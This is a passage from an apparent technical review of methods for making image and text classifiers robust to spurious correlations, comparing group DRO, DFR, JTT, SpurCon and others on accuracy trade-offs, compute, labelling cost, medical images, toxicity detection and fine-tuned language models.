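A protocol also has to specify how researchers choose the settings and the stopping point. "Just Train Twice" (JTT) reports that Learning from Failure beat CVaR DRO on both Waterbirds and CelebA when these were chosen by worst-group accuracy, but lost to it on both datasets when they were chosen by average accuracy.

The choice of when to stop training can by itself create or remove a ranking between methods. Izmailov and colleagues compared networks trained to the end with networks stopped when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. They then refitted the last layer of each network on group-balanced data, as in DFR. The table shows the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds in per cent, rounded.

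| Training | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69 | 91 |
| Group reweighting, trained to the end | 68 | 91 |
| Group reweighting, stopped early | 77 | 91 |
| Group DRO, trained to the end | 68 | 88 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91 | 90 |

Neither method improves on ERM without early stopping, but group DRO beats ERM by 22 points with it. To succeed here, group DRO therefore needs the labels used to choose the stopping point as well as the training labels that define its objective.

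Refitting removes almost all of these differences. Izmailov and colleagues report that, after refitting, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of their six datasets. They conclude that group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights existing features and does not learn better core features. The datasets included chest X-rays and satellite images, which look very different from the photographs used for pretraining, so the result does not depend entirely on features that could carry over unchanged.

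Choosing settings well requires enough minority examples in the validation data. The balanced Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, but it would have about 14 if it had the same mix as the training set. Suppose one setting has a true accuracy of 90% on that group and another has 80%. If the two networks make independent errors and ties are broken at random, validation would pick the worse setting nearly one time in four with 14 images, and about one time in a hundred with 133.

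Inferred groups can replace labelled ones only if scores on them rank networks correctly. Garg and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical. Over the course of training, the correlation between accuracy on their inferred groups and true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.92 on CelebA and 0.90 on coloured digits. It was 0.71 on skin lesions and only 0.43 on the digits with few eights. They attribute the last result to weak simplicity bias, because the network from the first round of training already classified many of the rare eights correctly.

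### Scarce data and a correlation that persists

In a reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested methods when good validation data are unavailable. They gave every method small training and validation sets, both with a very strong spurious correlation. They argue that earlier evaluations often had plenty of minority examples for tuning and therefore overestimated how well the methods work in practice. They made two versions of each synthetic and real dataset, one with the spurious feature distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

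They compared five ways to correct a network that already relies on the spurious feature. Two are familiar from earlier work, group DRO and DFR. The other three use techniques developed to explain a network's predictions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it by projection, at little computational cost.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction, then trains with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to it.
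- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes small changes to training images that would flip the network's prediction, and adds the changed images to the training data.

If CFKD replaces the lake behind a waterbird with a forest and the network switches its answer to "landbird", the network can learn from the new image that the background doesn't determine the label. CFKD doesn't need group labels for this, but it does need some outside source of knowledge that the altered image still shows a waterbird.

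The other four methods need group labels, so Delzer and Bender tested each one twice, once with the true groups and once with groups found with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a heatmap of the image regions that influenced each prediction and clusters the heatmaps, so a person can label a whole cluster at once instead of every image.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalization most consistently. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance. This is a serious limitation because the only other broadly suitable way to find the groups that Delzer and Bender knew of was labelling images by hand. They also found that the validation sets had too few minority examples for reliable tuning, so even methods given the true training groups could end up with poor settings.

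The finding about validation data is the most convincing, since it follows from the small number of images and agrees with the calculation above. The ranking is less certain. Only two of the methods compared are not based on explanations, and one of them, group DRO, started from an already biased network. The study did not test JTT or other methods that infer groups from mistakes. Bender was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, the top-ranked method, so the study is not a fully independent test of it.

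DFR's weaker results are still plausible because the size of its balanced set depends on the rarest group. DFR works well with 133 images per group, as on Waterbirds, but with only a handful, the new layer has too little data to learn which features to use.

### Whether the backbone matters more than the method

Most comparisons fix the backbone and change the method. Izmailov and colleagues also varied the backbone, training each one with ERM and then refitting its last layer. Architecture and pretraining greatly affected how well the refitted layer could use the core feature. Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly linearly with overall accuracy on data like the training data. A strong penalty on large parameters did not significantly improve results on most datasets. This fits their account of group DRO, which needs a strong penalty or early stopping to weight features well,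 but not to learn them.

Their best backbone was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The table compares its worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with that of the ResNet-50 on three datasets. One of these is FMOW, where networks classify land use in satellite images and the groups are world regions. Every network was trained with ERM.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69 | 44 | 31 |
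| ResNet-50, last layer refitted | 91 | 89 | 42 |
| ConvNeXt, last layer refitted | 97 | 92 | 50 |

In these experiments, refitting the last layer helped most, gaining 11 to 45 points with the ResNet-50. Changing the backbone gained 3 to 8 points, and replacing ERM with another training method before refitting gained at most one or two.

Three species in Waterbirds are mislabelled, so a network that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93%. ConvNeXt scores 97%, so some of its advantage must come from reproducing the wrong labels, which a stronger network can probably do better. The gains on CelebA and FMOW do not have this problem.

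It is harder to say whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Izmailov and colleagues cite a study by Ghosal and colleagues in which transformers did significantly better on several spurious-correlation benchmarks. Those transformers had been pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset than the one usually used to pretrain a ResNet-50, so the advantage may come from the data. In the experiments on mixtures of experts, a plain transformer beat a ResNet-50 on six of eight datasets but scored five points lower on Terra Incognita. Izmailov and colleagues also cite work that found data augmentation had a large effect on networks' preference for texture over shape, and architecture a fairly small one.

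The SpuCo results on SpuCoAnimals allow a rough comparison of pretraining with a robustness method:

| Starting point | ERM | Group balancing | Gain from balancing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9.5 | 41.1 | 31.6 |
| CLIP's image network | 39.0 | 69.9 | 30.9 |
| Gain from the CLIP network (points) | 29.5 | 28.8 | |

The two gains are about equal, and neither seems to replace the other. But the rows come from different versions of the study, so tuning and network design may explain part of the difference between them.

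The 2025 results of Aniraj and colleagues with a pretrained transformer, and of Zhang with larger networks, also suggest that the backbone has a large effect. A new method tested on a newer backbone may therefore outperform older methods because of the backbone.

Robustness methods are still useful with a strong backbone. Compared with ERM on the same pretrained vision transformer, the full method of Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 67.4% to 91.8% on CelebA, from 71.7% to 82.2% on MetaShift, and from 9.4% to 92.0% on coloured digits.

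## What the methods cost in accuracy, compute and labels

Methods that raise worst-group accuracy usually lower average accuracy, lengthen training, or require people to label the spurious feature in thousands of examples.

### Average accuracy lost and worst-group accuracy gained

ERM results vary so much between papers that a method's results are meaningful only relative to ERM in the same experiments. The table below therefore takes both figures in each comparison from a single paper. The most recent figures come from *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026), whose method freezes a pretrained image network and trains a small network on its features. Training pulls images of the same class together, most strongly when they come from the same patient but differ in the spurious feature. The baseline is a logistic regression on the same frozen features. One of the datasets, ISIC 2020,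 contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, and the spurious feature is whether a ruler is visible.

| Experiments | Dataset | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Change | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | CelebA | group DRO | 95.9 → 93.7 | −2.2 | 39.2 → 85.7 | +46.5 |
| Jeong and colleagues | CelebA | MEDRO | 95.9 → 92.2 | −3.7 | 39.2 → 89.4 | +50.2 |
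| Kirichenko and colleagues | CelebA | DFR | 95.3 → 91.3 | −4.0 | 46.9 → 88.3 | +41.4 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Waterbirds | group DRO | 95.5 → 96.1 | +0.6 | 23.5 → 84.1 | +60.6 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Waterbirds | MEDRO | 95.5 → 94.2 | −1.3 | 23.5 → 86.3 | +62.8 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Waterbirds | group DRO, strong penalty | 97.3 → 96.6 | −0.7 | 60.0 → 84.6 | +24.6 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Waterbirds | group DRO, strong penalty and adjustment for small groups | 97.3 → 93.7 | −3.6 | 60.0 → 90.5 | +30.5 |
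| Kirichenko and colleagues | Waterbirds | DFR | 98.1 → 94.2 | −3.9 | 74.9 → 92.9 | +18.0 |
| Nadir and colleagues | Waterbirds | SpurCon | 97.4 → 97.5 | +0.1 | 58.1 → 87.1 | +29.0 |
| Nadir and colleagues | ISIC 2020 | SpurCon | 98.2 → 79.9 | −18.3 | 0.0 → 65.0 | +65.0 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, no method lost more than four points of average accuracy, and every method gained at least 18 points of worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds averages are weighted by each group's share of the training data.

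Percentages don't show how many examples are gained or lost. CelebA has 19,962 test images, of which about 180 show blond men. Group DRO made about 440 more errors overall than ERM but classified about 84 more blond men correctly. MEDRO made about 300 more errors overall than group DRO and classified about seven more blond men correctly. Whether MEDRO is worth using over group DRO depends on how much worse it is to misclassify a blond man than anyone else.

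### When the loss is unavoidable

A spurious feature helps predict the label as long as the correlation holds. If the core feature leaves some cases unclear, ignoring the spurious feature therefore lowers a classifier's average accuracy on data like the training data.

The two-feature model that Garg and colleagues used to argue for separate heads can put a number on this. Take a spurious feature of strength 2, a core feature of strength 1 and 95% agreement between spurious feature and label. A classifier that adds the two features, weighted by their strengths, is right on 98.7% of majority examples and 9.0% of minority examples, so its average accuracy is

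$$0.95\times98.7\%+0.05\times9.0\%\approx94.2\%.$$

No classifier in this model can exceed 84.1% on an equal mix of majority and minority examples, so one that reaches 84.1% in its worst group must score exactly 84.1% in every group and on average. Achieving the best possible worst-group accuracy therefore lowers average accuracy by at least ten points, whatever the training method. If the core feature had strength 3, ignoring the spurious feature would give 99.9% in every group and lower average accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. The unavoidable loss thus depends on how clearly the network can detect the core feature.

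The effect on average accuracy also depends on the test data. When the correlation is absent from the test set, the spurious feature does not help there, and average accuracy can rise along with worst-group accuracy. In a five-class set of coloured digits, colour matches the class in 99.5% of training images but is unrelated to it in the test images. Garg and colleagues quote earlier results in which ERM averaged 20.1%, no better than guessing, and scored 0% on the worst group. Group DRO averaged 90.6% and scored 78.5% on the worst group.

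The 18-point accuracy loss on ISIC 2020 has more to do with how rare malignant lesions are. Only 115 of the 6,345 test images show one, so a classifier that calls every lesion benign would be 98.2% accurate, the same as the baseline's average accuracy. SpurCon caught at least 65% of the malignant lesions, or about 75, but wrongly flagged about 1,200 benign ones. It did not rank lesions better overall. The chance that a random malignant lesion scored higher than a random benign one was 86.3% for the baseline and 84.8% for SpurCon. Much of the gain therefore came from flagging more lesions, which also adds false alarms.

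A loss in average accuracy is avoidable if another classifier has both higher average accuracy and higher worst-group accuracy. On ISIC 2020, DFR had a plain average of 61.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 26.9%, while JTT reached 91.4% and 51.0% with the same type of network, so DFR's loss was avoidable. A likely cause is its small balanced set, since the validation data contain only about 24 malignant lesions with rulers. On Waterbirds, SpurCon's result suggests that a classifier can reach 87% worst-group accuracy without losing average accuracy, at least with features from CLIP. It is less clear whether one can reach 93% without a loss.

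Some losses in average accuracy result from tuning choices. When Jeong and colleagues varied $\gamma$, the weight of MEDRO's worst-case term, average accuracy rose until $\gamma$ was about 1, but worst-group accuracy peaked at 0.5. They chose 0.5 and so accepted a lower average. Their ERM baseline on Waterbirds also used the strong penalty designed for group DRO, which explains how group DRO could appear to gain 0.6 points of average accuracy. That gain is well within the variation between runs.

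Worst-group training can also lower average performance without improving worst-group performance. On PovertyMap, which tests networks on new countries, group DRO lowered the average correlation between predicted and true wealth from 0.78 to 0.75 and also lowered the worst-group correlation. MEDRO raised both correlations.

### Training time

Garg and colleagues timed seven methods on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The times are in minutes and include any first training run.

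| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 14.3 | 47.7 | 236.2 |
| DFR (last-layer retraining) | 19.7 | 148.2 | 64.6 |
| ExMap | 20.5 | 70.4 | 177.7 |
| Classification tree | 28.1 | 41.6 | 105.8 |
| CnC | 29.2 | – | 251.8 |
| GEORGE | 112.9 | 337.4 | 130.3 |
| JTT | 567.4 | – | – |

No method is fastest on all three datasets, and the differences in running time reflect the chosen length of training at least as much as the method. GEORGE trains two networks for the same length of time, so its first run on Waterbirds must have taken about 56 minutes. DFR also starts with an ordinary training run, but took under 20 minutes in total.

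JTT's 567 minutes have a similar explanation. Garg and colleagues attribute the time to the second stage, which repeats each misclassified example 50 times. If JTT misclassified about as many images as in *Just Train Twice*, some 257, the repeats made each pass only 3.6 times as long. JTT took 29 times as long as DFR, so most of the gap probably comes from more passes.

The tree trains quickly on CelebA partly because it discards examples to balance the leaves, which would speed up an ordinary network as well. Garg and colleagues also save time by training only the new heads, which hold about 1% of the parameters, for the first 30% of each later round. The tree's shape contributes little to its speed. On Waterbirds, where the tree trains on all the data, it was slower than EIIL, DFR and ExMap.

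The comparison is also limited because Garg and colleagues, who invented the tree, ran all the methods themselves and did not time ERM or group DRO. Group DRO should take little longer than ERM for the same number of passes, because its only extra work is to update one weight per group.

Nadir and colleagues ran a second comparison on ISIC 2020 with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Contrastive Adapters is an earlier method that also trains a small network on CLIP's features.

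| Method | Passes | Seconds per pass | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpurCon | 35 | 7.9 | 497 |
| JTT | 20 | 137.1 | 2,742 |
| Contrastive Adapters | 20 | 138.3 | 2,767 |
| DFR | 75 | 59.9 | 4,494 |

Here DFR was the slowest method and took 1.6 times as long as JTT, whereas on Waterbirds JTT took longer than DFR. Each DFR pass took less than half as long as a JTT pass, but DFR made almost four times as many passes. With 20 passes, DFR would have finished in about 1,200 seconds.

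SpurCon's passes are short because it leaves the large image network unchanged. Nadir and colleagues report a total of 497 seconds, but 35 passes of 7.9 seconds take only 277. They do not explain the other 220 seconds, which may include encoding the images or fitting the final classifier. The 497-second total is still less than a fifth of JTT's.

### Tuning, repeated runs and extra heads

The time taken to train a final network leaves out most of the computation used to produce it. If each of the 50 to 100 trials that Garg and colleagues ran per dataset had taken as long as the final training run, the search would have lasted 23 to 47 hours on Waterbirds and 35 to 69 hours on CelebA. The five final runs on Waterbirds took little more than two hours in total. Some trials presumably stopped early, but the search still took far longer than the training times in the table.

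Idrissi and colleagues trained 250 networks per method and dataset, while Jeong and colleagues trained only 19 per dataset for MEDRO, including three final runs. They avoided some tuning by fixing $\gamma$ at 1 in the eight-dataset comparison, although 0.5 had worked better in their first experiments.

A second training stage matters most when the search has to repeat it. If the first stage takes $T_1$, the second takes $T_2$, and researchers try $k$ settings for the second stage only, the total is

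$$T_1+k\,T_2.$$

DFR retrains only the last layer, so $T_2$ is tiny and 50 trials take little longer than one. For JTT, $T_2$ is a complete training run, so 50 trials would take up to 20 days on one processor at the speed Garg and colleagues measured on Waterbirds.

Extra heads add little compute. A two-class linear head on a ResNet-50 has about 4,100 parameters, while the backbone has more than 20 million. MEDRO's larger overhead comes from tracking $m^2$ losses, one for each pair of head and group, or 16 for four groups and 36 for six. The algorithm, as Jeong and colleagues write it, draws a new batch of examples for each pair, so four groups would need 16 batches per step. Drawing one batch per group and passing its features to all the heads would cut this to four. They report no running times, so it is unclear how much slower MEDRO is in practice.

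In theory, the extra losses should not slow convergence much, because their number enters the relevant part of the bound only as $\sqrt{\log m^2}$, about 1.4 times the corresponding term for group DRO. Training the gate separately adds another stage.

### Size and speed of the finished network

Most changes to the training objective don't affect the finished network's size or speed, but changes to the architecture can make it slower or faster. The second transformer in the masking method of Aniraj and colleagues probably nearly doubles the computation, while the experts in GMoE add only about 4%.

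OccamNets can reduce both model size and computation. With 1,000 output classes, the OccamNet version of ResNet-18 has 8 million parameters, compared with 12 million in the original. It is smaller because Shrestha and colleagues narrowed its layers from 64 to 48 channels to offset the parameters that the exits add. The same narrowing would shrink an ordinary ResNet-18 even more.

The OccamNet was slightly less accurate than the ResNet-18 on ordinary data. On 100 classes of ImageNet, its five best guesses included the correct class for 92.1% of images, compared with 92.6% for the ResNet-18. Five guesses among 100 classes is a lenient test, and the difference could be larger for the first guess alone.

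Early exits reduce computation further. On those ImageNet classes, 47.6% of images exited after the second of four blocks and 13.3% after the third. If every block requires the same computation and the exits require none, the average image used 2.9 blocks, a saving of 27%. By the same calculation, the saving is 37% on Biased MNIST, 22% on COCO-on-Places and 17% on BAR. These are upper estimates because each exit has its own convolutional layers. Early exits also save less time on large batches if the hardware has to wait for the slowest image. Training is no faster because it always uses the full depth.

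On Biased MNIST, the choice of exit barely affected accuracy, and cutting the network off after the second block would save more compute than the gates do. This might not work on natural photographs, where about half the images went through the whole network.

### How many labels each method needs

Adding group labels usually requires labelling only the spurious feature, because the class labels already exist. The next table shows the number of images to label and how long this would take, assuming five seconds per image.

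| Images with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training and validation images | 5,994 (8 hours) | 182,637 (254 hours) | group DRO |
| All validation images | 1,199 (1.7 hours) | 19,867 (28 hours) | JTT, EIIL, CnC, DFR |
| Part of the validation set | 119 (10 minutes) | 993 (1.4 hours) | JTT with reduced labels |
| Ten per group | 40 (3 minutes) | – | SpurCon |
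| None | 0 | 0 | GEORGE, ExMap, classification tree |

An annotator may need only five seconds to recognise a lake behind a bird, but a medical image may take much longer and require a specialist. Collecting group labels only for the validation set cuts the work by a factor of five on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA. Without any group labels, methods tuned on average accuracy can do worse than ERM.

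SpurCon uses 40 labels, but someone has to look through many more images to find ten examples of each rare group. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set, 56 are on land. A person looking through the waterbirds in random order would see about 195 before finding ten on land. Finding ten landbirds on water would take about another 199. The total is about 400 images, which is still far fewer than 5,994. SpurCon also uses the patient's identity in medical images and the bird's species in Waterbirds, information that most other methods do not use.

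Nadir and colleagues use the few labels to predict the rest. They average the features of the labelled images for each value of the spurious feature, then give every other image the value whose average its features most resemble. With so few labels, mistakes can substantially reduce accuracy. On ISIC 2020, making 20% of the hand-made labels wrong lowered SpurCon's worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 58.9%. This removed nearly all of its advantage over a reweighted logistic regression, which reached 58.6% with groups predicted from the original labels.

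Methods that train without group labels may still need special data. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, tuned OccamNets on validation images in which the spurious feature was not correlated with the label. Outside a synthetic dataset, someone has to know what the spurious feature is to collect such images.

### Several spurious features at once

If there are $C$ classes and the $j$-th spurious feature has $v_j$ possible values, crossing them all gives

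$$m=C\prod_j v_j$$

groups. The number of labels per image grows only by one with each feature, but the number of groups multiplies. Examples in which every correlation fails also become much harder to find. The table assumes two classes and two values per feature, with each feature independently matching the class in 95% of images.

| Spurious features | Groups | Losses MEDRO tracks | Images to search for ten in which no feature matches |
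|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 80,000 |
| 6 | 128 | 16,384 | 640 million |

Each additional feature makes the search for suitable images 20 times as long. With three features, finding ten such images would take many times more photographs than the smallest groups in Waterbirds, UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals contain. With six, labelling by hand is impractical. This affects DFR first because it depends most on the size of the rarest group.

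The same problem arises with fewer spurious features when each has many values. The five-class coloured digits have only one spurious feature, but its five colours combine with the five classes to make 25 groups. The 20 groups in which colour and class disagree average only about 13 images each, out of 54,000 training images. Biased MNIST is the extreme case, with ten million possible groups.

Methods that do not use group labels avoid this growth, but they may still make more errors as the number of spurious features increases. A two-class classification tree has at most eight leaves after three rounds, however many spurious features the data contain. Three such features produce 16 groups, so some groups must share a leaf. An OccamNet does not use groups and its size stays the same, but it still relied heavily on some of the six features in Biased MNIST.

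## Evidence from medical images, text and large pretrained models

Researchers created the spurious correlations in Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST by choosing each bird's background and each digit's colour. In hospital images and online comments, spurious correlations come from how people collected the data, so researchers don't know in advance how strong they are or whether networks rely on them.

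### Medical images

Besides the pneumonia network that relied on hospital markers, Delzer and Bender describe networks that seemed to detect cancer but were responding to staining patterns specific to a scanner or laboratory. Networks can also rely on signs of treatment. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube and then miss untreated patients.

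Nadir and colleagues tested remedies for this problem on chest X-rays from CheXpert. The network had to distinguish scans showing pneumothorax from scans with no finding, and the spurious feature was any medical device in the image. Of the 34,200 training and validation scans, only 690 show a pneumothorax without a device and 221 show a device without a finding. The devices are real, but the researchers probably chose scans to strengthen the correlation. Both classes split almost exactly 98 to 2 by their estimated device labels, which is unlikely by chance.

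They also used ISIC 2020, the skin-lesion dataset in which some photographs include a ruler. The table gives worst-group accuracy and accuracy averaged over test images, in per cent. BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP pretrained on biomedical images and text.

| Method | Image network | CheXpert, worst / average | ISIC 2020, worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | BiomedCLIP | 35.6 / 63.9 | 0.0 / 98.2 |
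| Logistic regression, groups reweighted | BiomedCLIP | 71.0 / 80.0 | 58.6 / 74.8 |
| SpurCon | BiomedCLIP | 73.0 / 80.7 | 65.0 / 80.3 |
| JTT | ResNet-50 | 57.3 / 71.1 | 51.0 / 91.4 |
| DFR | ResNet-50 | 58.6 / 69.3 | 26.9 / 61.2 |
| Contrastive Adapters | CLIP | 50.8 / 67.2 | 24.6 / 68.3 |

On CheXpert, reweighting accounts for 35 of the 37 points that SpurCon gains over plain logistic regression. The other three methods used networks without medical pretraining, so their lower scores may be due more to the networks than to the methods.

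The plain logistic regression on CheXpert is also suspiciously weak. A classifier trained without reweighting should beat a reweighted one on data with the same mix of groups as the training set, but this one scored 75.9% on that mix, compared with 84.4% for the reweighted version. Either it fitted the data badly or the test scans differ from the training scans in something besides the mix of groups. Part of the 35-point gain may therefore be unrelated to devices.

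The classifier's worst-group accuracy of zero on ISIC 2020 does not show that it relied on rulers. Its average accuracy was no better than that of calling every lesion benign. In the training and validation data, only 3.4% of lesions with a ruler and 1.5% of those without are malignant, so a classifier that used only the ruler would call every lesion benign, as would one that ignored the ruler and always chose the more common class.

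Reweighting then changed which group was worst. The 58.6% score must belong to the benign lesions with a ruler, with 366 of 625 classified correctly. No whole number of correct answers among the 27 malignant lesions with a ruler, or the 88 without one, rounds to 58.6%. The same score on the 5,605 benign lesions without a ruler would have pulled the average far below 74.8%. The worst group's errors were therefore now false alarms rather than missed cancers, a change that worst-group accuracy alone does not show.

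SpurCon gives extra weight to pairs of images of the same patient with and without the spurious feature, but how much this helps is less clear. On generated pictures of simple shapes, extra weight on comparable pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.5%. On ISIC 2020 validation data, however, a weight of 4 gave 67.5% and a weight of 50,000 gave 67.7%. These same-patient pairs may rarely have occurred in training on either medical dataset, because the researchers filled each batch to balance the groups, not to keep a patient's images together.

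The spurious labels that Nadir and colleagues estimated from a few hand-labelled images were also less reliable than they seemed. On CheXpert, the estimates ranked scans with and without devices well, scoring 97.3% on a measure where chance is 50%. But they assigned only 307 scans to the group with pneumothorax but no device, whose true size is 690, so they must have missed more than half of that group.

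Garg and colleagues tested their classification tree on the older ISIC 2019 photographs, where coloured patches appear mainly beside benign lesions. On images without patches, the tree scored 0.924 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.923 for group DRO and 0.922 for ERM. The tree detected the patches, since one easy leaf received 99.7% of the benign lesions that had them. But ERM was already about as accurate on images without patches, so the tree had almost nothing to correct.

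The other architectural results on medical images are mixed. OccamNets did worse than a pretrained ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, while MEDRO's extra heads and a transformer's added experts brought small gains. All of these tests used collected datasets rather than following a diagnostic system in use at a hospital.

### Toxic comments and identity words

Hate speech often names the groups it attacks. According to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), toxicity classifiers therefore learn to treat group names as a sign of toxicity and wrongly flag neutral and anti-racist comments. Passing uncertain cases to a human moderator solves this only if the classifier's confidence is equally reliable for every group.

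The correlation between identity mentions and toxicity in CivilComments occurs naturally. According to the counts in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), 16.4% of training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. The odds of toxicity are about 2.3 times as high when a comment mentions an identity, which can change a classifier's prediction on a borderline comment. But the correlation is much weaker than in Waterbirds, and a classifier that used only this feature would label every comment non-toxic, because most comments are non-toxic whether or not they mention an identity.

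Remedies still help when the groups are known, as resampling and group DRO did on CivilComments. MEDRO, which did better than group DRO there, is also a test of an architectural approach on text because it adds heads to a pretrained language model. Garg and colleagues leave language to future work.

A more recent method applies a penalty to the network's features as well as training for the worst group. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, average the features of each group. The difference between groups with the same label but different spurious features gives a spurious direction, $\Delta_s$. The difference between groups with different labels but the same spurious feature gives a core direction, $\Delta_c$. In a simplified model, they show that worst-group error is usually

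$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12 r_s\|\Delta_s\|-\tfrac12 r_c\|\Delta_c\|\right),$$

where $r_s$ and $r_c$ measure how closely the classifier's weights align with each direction, and $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. If the two products are 1 and 3, the error is 15.9%. Halving the first lowers it to 10.6%. The method, SCER, therefore adds a penalty on the first product and a reward for the second to a worst-group loss.

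Park and colleagues report that their method, SCER, has higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on image and text tasks. It beat group DRO by 12.6 points on Waterbirds, but it beat the best competing method by only 0.9 points there and 1.1 on MetaShift, and it tied on CelebA. The penalty formula, as printed, takes the absolute value of every coordinate of a difference, so a difference of (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the original. A classifier could therefore rely heavily on the real spurious direction without incurring the penalty.

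SCER needs group labels for the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) tries to avoid this annotation by searching a text classifier for shortcuts, checking whether they cause its predictions, and expressing them as logical rules that sort examples into groups. Methods that need group labels can then train on these groups. For evaluation on CivilComments, *UNMASK* divides the comments into 16 cells, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities.

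A classifier can have low accuracy for one group for reasons other than reacting to the identity word. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports that classifiers, including large language models, had accuracies from 41% to 100% depending on which social group a comment targeted. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet tended to do badly on the same groups, which may be because they share a bias or because the comments targeting those groups are harder to classify.

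*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) separates these explanations by changing only the identity in otherwise identical sentences. One language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test includes such sentences for only some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the differences in false alarms shrank towards zero. Differences in missed hate speech persisted, so the identity itself affected those errors.

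All of these studies test classifiers on labelled collections of text, not on a platform that uses them to moderate comments.

### Language models fine-tuned on spurious text

Researchers studying larger language models have mostly added the spurious feature to the data themselves, which lets them vary its strength. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts from one class, such as film reviews with one of the two possible ratings. The models had 22 million to 8 billion parameters, except for one with 24 billion.

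Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank determines the number of trainable parameters. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, rank 1 gives 2,048 trainable parameters and rank 64 gives 131,072.

In the training data for a model with 335 million parameters, half the reviews in one class had inserted text. The next table shows how many points higher the model's accuracy was on test reviews with the inserted text than on clean ones.

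| Rank | One date | One country | One HTML tag | Dates, 10% of length | Countries, 10% | HTML tags, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

A higher rank reduced the gap by more than half when insertion was heavy, but with a single insertion it increased the gap for countries and HTML tags, though not for dates. More capacity can therefore help or hurt, depending on how prominent the spurious feature is.

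These gaps understate the model's reliance on the date, because inserting a date that indicates the correct class can only help on reviews the model would otherwise have misclassified. When the researchers inserted a token associated with one class into reviews from any class, the model assigned nearly all of them to that class.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, the 24-billion-parameter model still showed a gap of 12.3 points with heavy insertion, so size did not prevent the problem. For the smallest model at rank 1, the gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000, although the paper concludes that longer training does not help. The study did not test group-robust training or architectural changes.

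In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) studied models that write answers instead of choosing a class. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and KTO, which uses answers marked good or bad. The table shows average accuracy in per cent when 10% and when 90% of the training data had the spurious pattern.

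| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, good answers contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic, good answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a text, good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a text, answer appears late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
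| Questions on a text, good answers are "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Planted words and dates barely affected accuracy, but they may still have affected the models' answers, because a correct answer with an unnecessary date added can still score full marks. The largest drop in accuracy came from training a model mostly to reply "no answer", which changes the task more than it adds a misleading clue.

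DPO looks more robust than supervised fine-tuning in that last case, but it may have changed the models less. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes over the data at almost seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO made only one pass. Larger size didn't help under supervised fine-tuning, where the 70-billion-parameter model fell by 40 points and the smallest by 32. Shuieh and colleagues compared ordinary training methods and did not test a remedy that uses groups.

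### Which feature a language model follows

Redwood Research's post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* examines which of two features a model learns when they always occur together. In one example, all the code in the training data was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. The researchers then tested the model on English code and Spanish prose. They ran 1,326 such experiments with 37 features, mainly on the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

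Each feature gets a strength $s$, much like a chess rating, and the difference in strength predicts how strongly the model favours one feature over the other:

$$D_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B.$$

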